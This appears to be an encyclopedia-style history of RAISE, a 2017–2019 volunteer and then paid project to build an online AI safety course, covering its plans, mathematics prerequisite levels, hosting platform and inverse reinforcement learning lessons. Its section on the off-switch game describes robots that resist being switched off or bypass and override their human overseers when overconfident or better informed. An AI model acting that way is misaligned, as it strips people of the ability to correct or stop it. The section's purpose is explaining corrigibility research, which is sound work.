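# The online AI safety course built by RAISE, 2017–2019

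## 2017 to spring 2018: the course plan and the pilot lesson made by volunteers

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a project to build an online course in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. Toon Alfrink, then a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, started it in 2017. The course was meant to prepare newcomers to do research. Volunteers made the first lesson, and a small paid team took over later. Production stopped in 2019 with most of the field still uncovered.

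The project grew out of LessWrong, a web forum and community focused on rational thinking and the risks of advanced AI. Many of the project's helpers also belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their time and money will do the most good. Alfrink announced the project on 15 June 2017 as Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia (AASAA).

In *Announcing AASAA* (2017), Alfrink counted about 50 AI safety researchers worldwide and argued that a shortage of talent was the main thing limiting the field. Alfrink had met many clever people who were willing to change careers but couldn't. They had to learn each concept from the paper that introduced it, usually with nobody to answer questions and no assurance of a job afterwards.

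The announcement linked to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that had named this problem three months earlier. Olah and Carter argued that a field builds up a debt when its researchers publish results without explaining them well. An author has to make the effort to explain a result only once, but every reader has to make the effort to understand it, so the debt grows with the audience. Their remedy was distillation, the reworking of research into clear explanations. They warned that this is often as hard as the original discovery, and that "we can't outsource distillation to less skilled non-experts". RAISE accepted their diagnosis but had a much weaker answer to their warning.

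One commenter questioned the premise about talent and asked for evidence. Alfrink pointed to a statement from November 2015 and offered to reconsider if it was out of date. The commenter replied that PhD positions in the area seemed very competitive, but was going on a single conversation. If that was right, the field was short of places for beginners as well as beginners, and a course could help only with the shortage of beginners.

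### The plan

RAISE announced that it would first distil the field into a free online course, "Introduction to AI safety", and then use the course to convince universities to teach the subject. Alfrink reasoned that most researchers settle on a topic they met as students, so early exposure should bring a sizable number of them into AI safety. The post marked this as an assumption to check. When questioned in the comments to *Announcing AASAA*, Alfrink admitted that the university phase was "still a bit vague" and said that the project was working only on the course for now.

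A fuller plan appeared on the LessWrong wiki, where Roy, Bloom and colleagues, in *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, divided the course into three categories:

- agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making
- machine learning safety
- AI macrostrategy, which presumably took in the high-level questions that the page raises elsewhere, such as how to prevent an arms race over AI

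Only agent foundations had any settled topics, which were corrigibility (the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off) and decision theory.

Learners would first need probability theory, decision and game theory, computability theory, logic and linear algebra. They would also need some philosophical reading, for which the page lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the LessWrong essays known as the sequences, and the blog Wait But Why. The project had originally aimed at any student, but by the time of the wiki page it had narrowed its audience to people who were already "philosophically aligned", with academics as a possible later audience. The intended learner was therefore someone with a technical degree who already believed that advanced AI was dangerous but had no guide to the papers.

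Roy and colleagues described how they hoped that route would look in 2020. A reader would finish Wait But Why's long article on superintelligence and follow a link to a series of articles on the mathematics, which would end with a link to the course. The assignments would need no human marker but would still give some idea of a student's competence. A recruiter would read the interesting submissions and pick out promising people, and everyone who finished would get a certificate.

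Some of those assignments would be open research problems. In the example on the page, the student learns that evidential decision theory (choose the act that would be the best news) improves on causal decision theory (choose the act with the best effects) but still has flaws. The student then spends at least ten minutes looking for a theory without those flaws and submits anything useful. It's a nice idea, but it doesn't fit well with the self-marking, because no software of 2018 could have judged a new decision theory. That left the one recruiter to judge all of these answers.

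The page also has a sample unit on value learning (how a machine could learn what people want) and corrigibility. It opens with a preview, an informal lecture explaining the value learning problem, and assignments. A five-minute story then shows an agent keeping its creators from pushing the off-button, and a second informal lecture explains corrigibility. The mathematics follows, first as text, then as a video of the lecturer solving example problems, and finally as problems for the student. This order reflects the planners' stated rule that the content should decide the form. A story is enough to explain why a badly chosen goal is dangerous, but a formal result needs its mathematics. For ideas that nobody has formalised, a thought experiment may be the best available form.

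### From papers to film

The volunteers found it hard to reach a high-level understanding of a topic alone, so they formed a weekly study group and set it up to produce course material as they learned. They began with corrigibility and meant to reuse the process for every later unit.

Members of the group first summarised the papers. They drew mind maps of the subject from the summaries, then used the maps to choose a set of videos and drafted a script for each. Under the plan, a content developer would go over one draft about once a week with the lecturer, Robert Miles, who already ran a YouTube channel on AI safety. Miles would change the script to his taste before filming. Finished videos went to a second kind of meeting, where each participant wrote assignments for part of a lecture and tried to solve everyone else's. The best assignments went into the course.

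Miles filmed with a lightboard, a transparent board that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. Alfrink travelled to London to help build the lightboard. The lectures were split into segments of three to six minutes, with questions and small assignments in between.

RAISE wanted to break down each idea and explain it afresh, because it thought a good explanation adds shortcuts that the original lacks. This approach is close to what Olah and Carter meant by distillation. It is slower than following the structure of the existing papers, a method RAISE had tried in an early version and rejected.

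The wiki's list of roles, last updated on 31 January 2018, gives the minimum hours and the technical understanding that each role required.

| Role | Minimum time per week | Technical understanding | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility for the project | 1 full day | superficial | Toon Alfrink, Veerle de Goederen, Remmelt Ellen, Johannes Heidecke, Mati Roy |
| Content developer (paid) | 2 full days | near-complete | nobody |
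| Lecturer | 1 full day | thorough | Robert Miles |
| Study group member | 4 hours | none | 13 people, including Miles and three of the managers |
| Software developer | 2 days | not stated | nobody listed |

The most important gap was the lack of a content developer, who was to coordinate the study group, review its work and help Miles understand the material. An earlier revision of *Road To AI Safety Excellence* had a role called "writing material" that required thorough understanding. The revised page replaced that role with the study group, whose members summarised the papers and drafted the scripts but needed no technical background. Some members doubtless knew a great deal, but a design in which beginners distil the papers and one expert checks them depends on having the expert. In early 2018 RAISE had only Miles, for about a day a week.

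A commenter on the original announcement had raised a similar worry, saying that the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained things part-time, and that dedicated explainers had produced nothing as good. Another commenter replied that universities work this way and get some teachers who hate teaching.

### The pilot lesson and the off-switch game

The first finished lesson went online as "Corrigibility 1". A reader who looked through it called it a decent introduction to one paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues presented a model of shutdown.

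The paper starts from the familiar worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what changes if the machine is trying to satisfy a human's preferences and is unsure what they are.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the value of the outcome to the human. The human knows what the action is worth, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its value.

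Suppose the robot gives a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human permits the good action and stops the bad one.

So the robot waits. Waiting is better than acting by 4, which is the expected harm that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). The paper's first theorem generalizes this: with a rational human, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (here 6) and the expected harm avoided in the cases where it is bad (here 4). The incentive is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible.

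The result depends on the assumption that the human's choice tracks the value of the action. If a coin toss replaces the human and stops the robot half the time, waiting yields only 1, less than the 2 from acting. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.01. With these symmetrical stakes, the robot defers only while the human's error rate is lower than the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad, so an overconfident robot will override even a careful person.

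Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more realistic human, one who errs mostly when little is at stake. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Sometimes the robot should even override the human. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose.

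A second assumption is easier to miss: the human in this game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it and found that an AI may do best to bypass a perfectly rational human. In their example a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The deletion code suits either the old version or the new, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running the code is worth the following:

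| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can judge only by the version. The person refuses on 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the pair gets 3, −1, 0 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 7/4. Always deferring is therefore worse, even though the person has made no mistake and fully shares the AI's goal. This problem is most serious for systems that know far more than their overseers, where the original theorem would be most useful.

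RAISE's reading list already included some objections that predated the 2024 result. Among the nine papers it had identified on or near corrigibility were "Should robots be obedient?", by Smitha Milli and colleagues, and Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL framework". As *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates it, Milli and colleagues found that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their literal orders. Carey questioned the assumption that robot and human share exactly the same payoff. The pilot was the start of a unit that would have taught the theorem and, if it covered the whole list, much of the case against relying on it.

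### Three months a lesson

RAISE appealed for money in about March 2018. It wrote in the post that the project had begun with a brainstorm nine months earlier, and the project was announced in June 2017, so the estimated date should be right to within a few weeks. By then, RAISE reported, the study group had produced 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts and 4 recordings of paper presentations, along with the pilot lesson. A platform for teaching statistics, run by a local effective altruist, had agreed to host the lessons for free.

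The pilot had taken about three months, with each volunteer working about four hours a week. RAISE estimated that about 60 percent of the work for another six or seven lessons was already done. At its current pace, it expected to finish corrigibility in about 6 months and all of AI safety in more than 5 years, but it wanted to finish each unit in at most 3 months and the whole course in at most 2 years.

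The short-range estimate is reasonably plausible. Each of the six or seven lessons had 40 percent of a three-month job left, which comes to seven or eight months in total, and the group could expect to speed up with practice. The long-range estimate is much less certain, because nobody had decided what the other units were. Two years would allow for eight units the size of corrigibility, at three months each, but that number is a guess about the extent of a field that RAISE had not yet mapped.

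It blamed the slow pace mainly on turnover. Volunteers had no contract and many left, so the organisers kept having to train new ones. The organisers couldn't plan far ahead without knowing who would turn up, and they found quality hard to control because judging a newcomer's work takes time. In *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), Alfrink wrote that more than 80 people had signed up at the start but that most never came consistently. Even if all thirteen people on the wiki's list had worked four hours each, the total would have been only 52 hours a week, somewhat more than one full-time job.

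The appeal had two targets of $30,000 each. The first would cover a year's expenses: a content developer for two days a week, a software developer for one day a week, payments to Miles and one of the managers, and $2,400 for other expenses. The second would pay the management team for a combined three days a week, hire an animator for one day a week, give each of the two developers an extra day, and leave $1,200 over. These were small sums for a staff. Even if RAISE met both targets, the content developer, on whom the course's quality depended, would work only three days a week. RAISE also said that it could use well over $200,000 before reaching diminishing returns, and that its ultimate vision was "a campus", with the course as a beginning.

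The appeal ended with the encouragement that making a course isn't hard, since one person at a university often does it in weeks. Alfrink later traced this belief to working as a student assistant for a professor who planned an entire course with the assistants the day before it started. Unlike AI safety, that course already had a syllabus and a well-understood subject. RAISE should probably have given more weight to its own figure of three months for one lesson than to this comparison.

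Readers were encouraging, and several donated. The reader who had praised the pilot also asked why RAISE wanted to use introductory material to help effective altruists change careers, when it could make safety research easier for computer science PhD students, and why it should build a campus when universities exist.

RAISE had no official view, so Alfrink gave his own. He thought both approaches were valid, but that universities were poorly suited to the task. A bachelor's degree takes three years whatever the subject, and students get little personal attention. He guessed that Dutch students worked about 15 hours a week, when they needed to work 60 or more given the stakes. Academics had no time to write good explanations because they had to keep publishing. Getting from high school to useful work took at least five years, but could take about two. Any one of these faults might be fixable,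 but Alfrink thought reforming an old bureaucracy would take more effort than building something new.

This was very different from the June 2017 announcement, which had described academia as a giant research machine that the field was failing to use. It also answers only half the question, because nearly all of Alfrink's complaints concern undergraduate teaching. PhD students in computer science have already finished that, along with most of the mathematics on RAISE's list of prerequisites. They needed much less, perhaps just a good guide to the papers. The strongest complaint, about explanations, does apply to them, but it is a reason to write the course and has no bearing on who should take it.

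RAISE had not chosen a subject to follow corrigibility, though value learning seemed the natural one. Around this time it asked specialists who knew the literature of a whole subfield, such as agent foundations or the machine learning side of AI safety, to list the sections and subsections for that part of the course and the papers each should be based on. Because it knew they had little time, RAISE made checking the scripts optional, which left the study group and Miles responsible for the lessons' accuracy. Meanwhile, a second team inside RAISE had begun writing lessons on the prerequisite mathematics, a project that Alfrink's group thought "too good to pass up".

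## May 2018 to July 2019: the mathematics prerequisites and the Grasple platform

The second team built on a study track in mathematics for people who wanted to work on AI safety, which Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had created in 2015 and then abandoned. RAISE learned of the track in the spring of 2018, when it held at least 20 weeks of material. Istre and Fowler agreed to work with RAISE to extend it, and it appeared on LessWrong as "Fundamentals of Formalisation". RAISE planned to publish a level every Friday from 4 May 2018.

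Roy and colleagues had suggested two ways to teach the prerequisites: writing a series of articles on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics, or pointing students to an existing course that was good enough. The track was closer to the second, since each level assigned chapters of published textbooks and RAISE did not have to write its own explanation of logic. The track was meant to cover the fifth of a bachelor's degree that would give a student four fifths of the relevant concepts. In the long run, RAISE wanted a path that any high-school graduate could follow.

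RAISE also promised that anyone who finished the whole track should be able to understand most work in AI safety. That promise was far too strong, because the track covered only two of the five mathematical prerequisites on the project's wiki page, logic and computability theory. It added set theory, which was not on the list, but never had levels on probability theory, decision and game theory, or linear algebra.

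### The levels

The track's main path had 20 levels, of which 13 went online.

| Level | Subject | Announced | What the student should then be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic logic | 4 May 2018 (planned date) | Translate arguments into formal logic, judge whether they are valid, and explain how to prove the basic kinds of statement |
| 2 | Basic set theory | May or early June 2018 | Calculate unions, intersections and differences, prove two sets equal, and apply the basic axioms |
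| 3 | Relations and enumerability | 9 June 2018 | Define functions in terms of sets, prove a function one-to-one or onto, and explain which sets a list can exhaust |
| 4 | Formal semantics | 16 June 2018 | Work out whether a sentence is true in a given model, and build models |
| 5 | Formal proof | 9 July 2018 | Derive formulas in a system called natural deduction, and explain how formal proof differs from informal proof |
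| 6 | Turing machines and the halting problem | 23 July 2018 | Write simple Turing machine programs and outline why the halting problem has no solution |
| 7 | Equivalence relations and orderings | 10 August 2018 | Relate equivalence relations to partitions, and name two kinds of ordering |
| 8 | Induction and abacus machines | 3 February 2019 | Explain proof by induction and write simple abacus programs |
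| 9 | Natural numbers as sets | No announcement found | Explain how to construct the natural numbers from sets, and prove facts about them by induction |
| 10 | Recursive functions | 13 March 2019 | Read and write the formal notation, and distinguish primitive recursion from recursion |
| 11 | Set-theoretic recursion | 13 March 2019 | State the recursion theorem, use it to create functions, and explain the axioms of arithmetic |
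| 12 | Equivalence of notions of computability | 13 March 2019 | Describe how to code Turing machines as numbers, and explain what a universal machine is |
| 13 | Isomorphisms | No announcement found | Define isomorphism and prove that two structures have the same form |

Alfrink introduced the first two levels. The forum user philip_b posted the announcements from *Fundamentals of Formalisation Level 3* until March 2019, when RAISE's own account took over. Neither account announced level 9. It must have gone online between 3 February 2019, when RAISE listed only the two halves of level 8 as new, and 13 March, when RAISE expected students to have seen the natural numbers built from sets. Level 13 was online by July.

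In level 4, a model is a world in which a sentence is true or false. "Every number has a larger one" is true if the world contains all the natural numbers and false if it contains only 1, 2 and 3. In level 7, an equivalence relation is a way of treating different things as the same for some purpose. For example, having the same remainder when divided by 3 is an equivalence relation that splits the whole numbers into three groups. *Fundamentals of Formalisation Level 7* says that such notions look random at this stage but are tools for later modelling.

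Levels 6, 8, 10 and 12 build towards a single result. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. An abacus machine has an unlimited supply of registers instead of a tape, each holding a number that the program can raise or lower by one. Recursive functions are defined without a machine, by a value at zero and a rule for getting from each number to the next. Addition, for example, is defined by *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. Primitive recursion allows only this kind of definition, while full recursion also allows an open-ended search for the first number with some property, which may never finish.

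Level 12 shows that Turing machines and recursive functions can compute the same things. This is evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which says that both can compute anything a mechanical procedure can.

### Inside a level

A level opened with its main ideas, a list of what the student had to be able to do before moving on, and a reason why the subject mattered. The student then read the assigned textbook sections and worked through selected exercises. Students who thought they already knew the subject could skip to the final questions to check. *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1* offered this option from the start. RAISE wrote these questions itself, more to test knowledge than to give practice, and called them challenges.

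The selected exercises came with hints. In one exercise from level 2, the student has to prove that a certain set built from two sets A and B exists. Following the hints, the student finds a set that contains A and B, then a set that contains all the elements of A and B, and finally picks out the wanted elements with the comprehension schema, the rule that any property defines a subset of an existing set. The student still has to name the axioms behind the first two steps, pairing and union. For a reader without a teacher, the hints were probably the most useful thing Istre and Fowler added to the books.

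Level 6 shows how far the material could go in one lesson. The halting problem, as Trinity College Dublin's *The Halting Problem* states it, is to determine whether a given Turing machine halts on a given input. A solution would be a single machine that always stops and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The proof that there is no such machine is short:

1. Suppose there is one, and call it H. Given any program and any input, H outputs the right answer.
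2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out whether P would halt on its own text. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If it is no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, then H must have output yes, which sends D into the loop. If D loops, then H must have output no, which makes D stop.
4. Either way there is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

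The proof uses the diagonalization of level 3. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, D differs from every row in at least one place, because it does the opposite of what each program does on its own text. But D is itself a program, so it should have a row in the table.

The argument rules out only a method that works for all programs. For many individual programs the question is easy to answer, and an engineer who wants guarantees can use only those. Level 6 required only the basic idea of the proof, which seems right for a first encounter.

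### The pace, and the rebuilding of 2018–19

RAISE dropped its weekly schedule with the first post and moved to one level every two weeks. A study group was working one week ahead of the series to write the added questions, and RAISE found that it would have to cut corners to keep up. The challenges for level 1 were still unfinished on publication, and *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1* warned students that completing them wouldn't yet show a full understanding.

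RAISE roughly kept to the slower schedule over the summer. Counting from 4 May, it published seven levels in 14 weeks, or one about every 16 days, while the volunteers on the main course had needed three months for the pilot lesson. Lessons that point to a textbook take much less work than lessons that replace a set of papers. In a note added to *RAISE post-mortem* in November 2021, Alfrink later concluded that the main difference between RAISE and a newer course that looked likely to succeed was the newer course's use of existing materials. Alfrink was "honestly perplexed" that nobody around RAISE had thought of this. One of RAISE's own teams had been using existing materials since 2018, though for mathematics, where good textbooks existed.

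After level 7, the team stopped publishing for almost six months to rebuild its existing lessons. RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, posted on 3 February 2019, describes the result. In the old lessons, students had to read a section of the textbook, solve certain numbered problems in it and then solve additional problems from RAISE. The new lessons still required the textbook, but they included the problems along with solutions, which many textbooks leave out. RAISE also made its additional problems optional and advised students to skip them unless they needed practice.

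The team also divided level 1 into smaller parts. It had 45 pages of reading and could take a newcomer to logic 10 hours, which was a lot for the first week of a course meant for people who were working or studying. The team released level 8 in two parts from the start, 8.1 on induction and 8.2 on abacus machines.

The rebuilding was sensible, but it took a lot of time. At a pace of one level every two weeks, all 20 levels would have been online by the end of January 2019, but seven were still missing when RAISE closed that summer.

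### Grasple

RAISE settled on a platform before it had much material to put on it. The statistics platform ihatestatistics had agreed to host the lessons. In January 2018, Roy and colleagues had put the chance of using it at about 60 percent, and they thought statistics was close enough to AI for the software to suit the course. In its June 2018 announcements, RAISE directed students to an "ihatestatistics course", and in those of 2019 it directed them to Grasple. This was the same platform under a new name. Utrecht University's *Statistics* describes Grasple as "formerly known as 'I hate statistics'".

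At Utrecht, students used Grasple to practise statistics and take progress tests, and their teachers could follow what they did. Grasple is less suited to pure mathematics. A program can easily check a calculated average, but most of the exercises from level 2 on ask for a proof, and a correct proof can take many forms. Roy and colleagues had anticipated this problem and wrote that the quality of the answer-checking software would determine the quality of the questions. They wanted a developer to write better software, but nobody had taken the job. As a simpler substitute, RAISE added solutions in 2019. Students could compare their work with these, but a student with a different proof still had to judge whether it was correct.

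Readers needed an account to see a lesson. A commenter on *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 2* guessed that many more people would sign up if they could sample the content first. When the first lesson on another subject appeared in March 2019, a reader complained of a login wall, and RAISE promised to make clear in the post that an account was needed.

The angriest complaint came in February 2019, from a reader who had registered and was then asked to pay 34 euros. RAISE replied that registration and access were free and asked where the paywall was. The reader tried again in a clean browser, found that a script had apparently led to a different course, and apologised. RAISE's course had no paywall, but visitors would have been less likely to end up in the wrong place if they could have read a page of the lesson before registering.

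According to Open Education Global's *Grasple*, the company worked with universities such as Delft and Utrecht to release open exercises that anyone could use without an account, and won an award for this in 2019. It is unclear whether RAISE's longer lessons would have fitted that format.

The textbooks were a bigger barrier than the account. The lessons were free, but students had to buy one book for set theory and another for computability. According to the reading lists, only levels 1, 4 and 5 and the induction half of level 8 required neither book.

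### The map of July 2019

On 17 July 2019, after closing all its projects, RAISE posted the entire curriculum on LessWrong under the title "RAISE AI Safety prerequisites map entirely in one post". The post takes about 40 minutes to read and doesn't require an account, an issue the commenter on level 2 had raised a year earlier. RAISE still recommended the online version where one existed, because it had solutions, corrected some mistakes and gave a greater sense of progress.

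The map divides the material into three paths, with 5 levels of logic and proof, 12 of set theory and 10 of computability theory. The main path combines these into 20 levels. One of the mistakes is still in the text. The fourth level of the set theory path assigns two textbook sections, on recursion and arithmetic, and the fifth assigns both again with the same exercises.

The seven levels that never went online include most of the material that the map links directly to AI. Level 14 covers the undecidability of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". For any Turing machine, one can write a set of sentences describing how it works and a further sentence stating that it halts, so that the further sentence follows from the set exactly when the machine halts. A general method for deciding whether one sentence follows from others would therefore solve the halting problem, which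 is impossible, so no such method exists. RAISE concluded that an artificial general intelligence would be limited in deriving proofs, much as people are.

Levels 15 to 18 cover the sizes of sets, the real numbers, model theory and infinite numbers. Two of the four are electives and come with warnings, including that the section on ordinals is "probably way more ordinal theory than you'll need".

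Levels 19 and 20 lead to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The student first learns to give every formula a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about arithmetic. The student can then write a sentence that is true exactly when the system has no proof of it. A consistent system can't prove that sentence, and by a related argument it can't prove its own consistency. The map treats this as part of the central problem in building a general AI, which is how a formal system could extend itself to cover new problems when every such system has truths it can't prove.

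A note at level 17 introduces completeness, the property that whatever holds in every model of the premises has a formal proof, and then describes it as impossible to prove. Gödel proved it for first-order logic, and the assigned chapter is about that result. This seems to be a confusion with a different result, that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot settle every arithmetical question. Istre surely knew the difference and probably worded the note hastily, but a beginner could not have known that.

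### Which mathematics, and how much

Before level 1 came out, readers questioned the track's choice of subjects, which did not include machine learning. One asked whether the promise about understanding most AI safety work meant only the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group most closely associated with agent foundations, or also that of machine learning laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

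Istre replied that the track was a sketch of one part of the plan and that machine learning would come later. MIRI's approach, Istre said, had been the natural place to start for someone whose academic background was purely in the foundations of mathematics. The track's contents depended on what its author knew, and RAISE had adopted it because it was available.

Other commenters offered a better defence. Universities already taught machine learning, but there was no obvious degree for someone who wanted to work on agent foundations, and a curated reading list could help people past university age. Istre agreed that the track should complement existing resources, and compared the situation to being handed a map of a whole mountain range and wished good luck. The track was meant to mark the easiest trails for a given person's background.

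But another commenter pointed out that logic and computability already had plenty of good resources too. Neither side of the field had material on how to get from the background knowledge to the right research questions, and the track didn't attempt to provide it. A reader made much the same point in February 2019, saying that the best textbook on set theory was probably good enough already and that RAISE might add more by covering recent machine learning. RAISE answered that its main track dealt with the machine learning side of safety. That was true, but it left students of the main track without any preparation in probability or linear algebra.

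The sharpest questions came after RAISE announced levels 10 to 12 of its *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* in March 2019. A commenter said that the topics were what a computer science student covers in the first two years, and doubted that this was enough for MIRI's kind of research. The commenter compared the course with the studies of TurnTrout, a forum user who had written about preparing for such research and had studied linear algebra, analysis and other subjects at closer to graduate depth. The commenter also asked whom the course was for, how competent they would be at the end, and how many months of material there would be.

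A full-time content developer at RAISE replied that the overview page showed only examples of its subjects. The main aim was to map all of AI safety and explain each concept, at depths that might suit several audiences. Students should end up almost as well off as if they had read the papers, though RAISE was still testing whether that would hold for the average student. The developer couldn't say how long the course would be, but early figures suggested it took less time than finding and reading the papers. The prerequisites were a second, bottom-up approach that RAISE was trying "because why not".

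Nearly all of this was about the main track, and it did not settle whether someone who finished the prerequisites could start on MIRI's papers. The commenter was a little harsh about the level, since few second-year students reach the incompleteness theorems, but RAISE never put the part containing those theorems online. The criticism about breadth was right, and RAISE's own list of prerequisites supports it.

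A commenter on the July map went further and asked why AI safety research should need much mathematics at all. The commenter argued that people bred docile sheep long before anyone understood genetics, and that the key insight into safe AI might likewise fit into a few plain sentences. The commenter also worried that a list like this one would convince capable people that they could never contribute.

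In the longest reply, another commenter accepted the history of breeding but drew the opposite conclusion. This commenter argued that trial and error gives results without guarantees, and that machine learning already showed the consequences. Researchers had submitted about five defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a neural network) to a conference, the commenter recalled, and others had broken every one before it took place. The commenter concluded that mathematics was needed to design systems that provably lacked such flaws. The first commenter partly conceded, saying that it might take mathematics to prove an insight correct or to find where it fails.

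This is a good argument for learning proof but a weaker one for these 20 levels, because its examples are failures of neural networks, and analysing those takes mostly probability, linear algebra and optimisation. A third commenter, who knew a little about many areas of mathematics, suggested the more modest standard that a safety researcher needs to be able to reason mathematically. That roughly means knowing one area well enough to trust one's intuition in it and fill in the rigour afterwards. By that standard, the choice of set theory and logic matters much less, and the early levels on how to write a proof were the most valuable part of the track.

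## February to April 2019: the lessons on inverse reinforcement learning and on iterated distillation and amplification

While one team worked on the mathematics, RAISE gradually switched from volunteers to paid workers for the main course. Its funding covered about one full-time worker at a fairly low wage, never for more than two months ahead. Alfrink later recalled spending nearly all of the time on overhead while others made the content, with little left to review their work.

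About a year into the project, which would be mid-2018, RAISE moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. The hotel housed people working on effective altruism projects at little or no cost, so the same money could support more staff. The content team RAISE started there grew to about four full-time workers and produced lessons much faster. When RAISE was recruiting in June 2019, *Our plan for 2019-2020* offered free living at the hotel but did not promise a salary.

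*EA Hotel Fundraiser 2*, an early 2019 appeal describing the hotel's residents, introduces three members of the team. Alfrink ran RAISE and helped manage the hotel. Davide Zagami, who had a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and was largely self-taught in AI safety, led content development. Hoagy Cunningham had graduated in philosophy, politics and economics in 2017 and was studying mathematics, neuroscience and computer science independently. Cunningham's job was to transfer an existing series of posts to RAISE's platform and add exercises. The appeal doesn't name anyone for the other set of lessons, though Zagami, as head of content, presumably had a large part in them.

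The people writing the lessons were still fairly new to the subject. The 2018 plan had called for an expert to oversee the content, and nobody on the team was clearly one. Working full time gave them a much better chance of becoming experts than the volunteers had, and researchers readily advised RAISE on which topics to cover. But Olah and Carter's warning about leaving distillation to non-experts still applied, and Alfrink, who had started the project without much technical knowledge, could not be relied on to catch subtle mistakes.

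### The launch

On 26 February 2019, *RAISE is launching their MVP* announced that lessons would appear regularly from the following Monday. The MVP (minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that people can use) had two tracks. RAISE had distilled a set of research papers itself for the track on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and had largely adapted the track on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) from posts by the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

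RAISE planned to publish an IRL lesson every Monday for about ten weeks and a batch of IDA lessons every Thursday for four weeks. It advised students to set aside one full day a week for each track, and promised to keep the lessons online for anyone who preferred to work at their own pace. The IRL track ended up with eight lessons, so the two tracks together came to about twelve days of study. That was a respectable amount for a team of four, but it covered only two subjects, and RAISE had once hoped to cover the whole field in two years.

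The launch post also invited students to join a testing panel. RAISE would guide members through the lessons and interview them in depth, especially about what confused them most. This was a good idea, because lesson writers who have just worked through a set of papers easily forget what they found hard.

### The inverse reinforcement learning track

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most of it. IRL starts from behaviour and tries to infer the reward. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on a paper from January 2019, describes a very naive plan that made IRL interesting to safety researchers. Developers would apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function representing human values, then train an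 AI to maximise it. Researchers recognised many problems with this plan, and RAISE's first lesson covered one of the most basic.

| Lesson | Date in 2019 | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March | Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the problem of degeneracy |
| 2 | 11 March | Mitigating degeneracy: multiple experimentation |
| 3 | 18 March | Mitigating degeneracy: feature matching |
| 4 | 25 March | Maximum Entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL |
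| 5 | 4 April | Maximum Causal Entropy IRL |
| 6 | 8 April | Querying the human: Active Reward Learning |
| 7 | 15 April | Generalizing human-robot cooperation: Cooperative IRL |
| 8 | 22 April | Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning |

RAISE published the eight lessons in eight weeks, far faster than the volunteers had worked, though the team had prepared at least some of the material in advance. Every lesson came out on its scheduled Monday except lesson 5, which, according to *IRL 5/8*, RAISE delayed by three days to avoid interfering with a randomized controlled trial of the course. The trial gave no positive result.

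The IRL lessons were probably text, unlike the filmed lectures originally planned. Their announcements mention supplementary lessons but no videos, and in March 2019 a content developer at RAISE wrote about students reading the material.

The lessons required a Grasple login, so the explanation below is based on their titles and on the research literature, lectures and tutorials about the methods. RAISE may have presented some of the methods differently.

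### From degeneracy to maximum entropy

Degeneracy means that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent walks to state B and stays there, and every other state has a reward of 0. This behaviour is optimal whether the reward in B is 1 per step or 100. It is also optimal if the reward in B is 0, because all policies then earn the same. So the behaviour rules out little besides a negative reward in B.

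This matters when the learner has to act in a new situation. A robot that must give up a reward of 10 to spend one step in B should do so if B is worth 100, but not if B is worth 1. Watching the agent walk to B a thousand more times would not reveal which value is correct.

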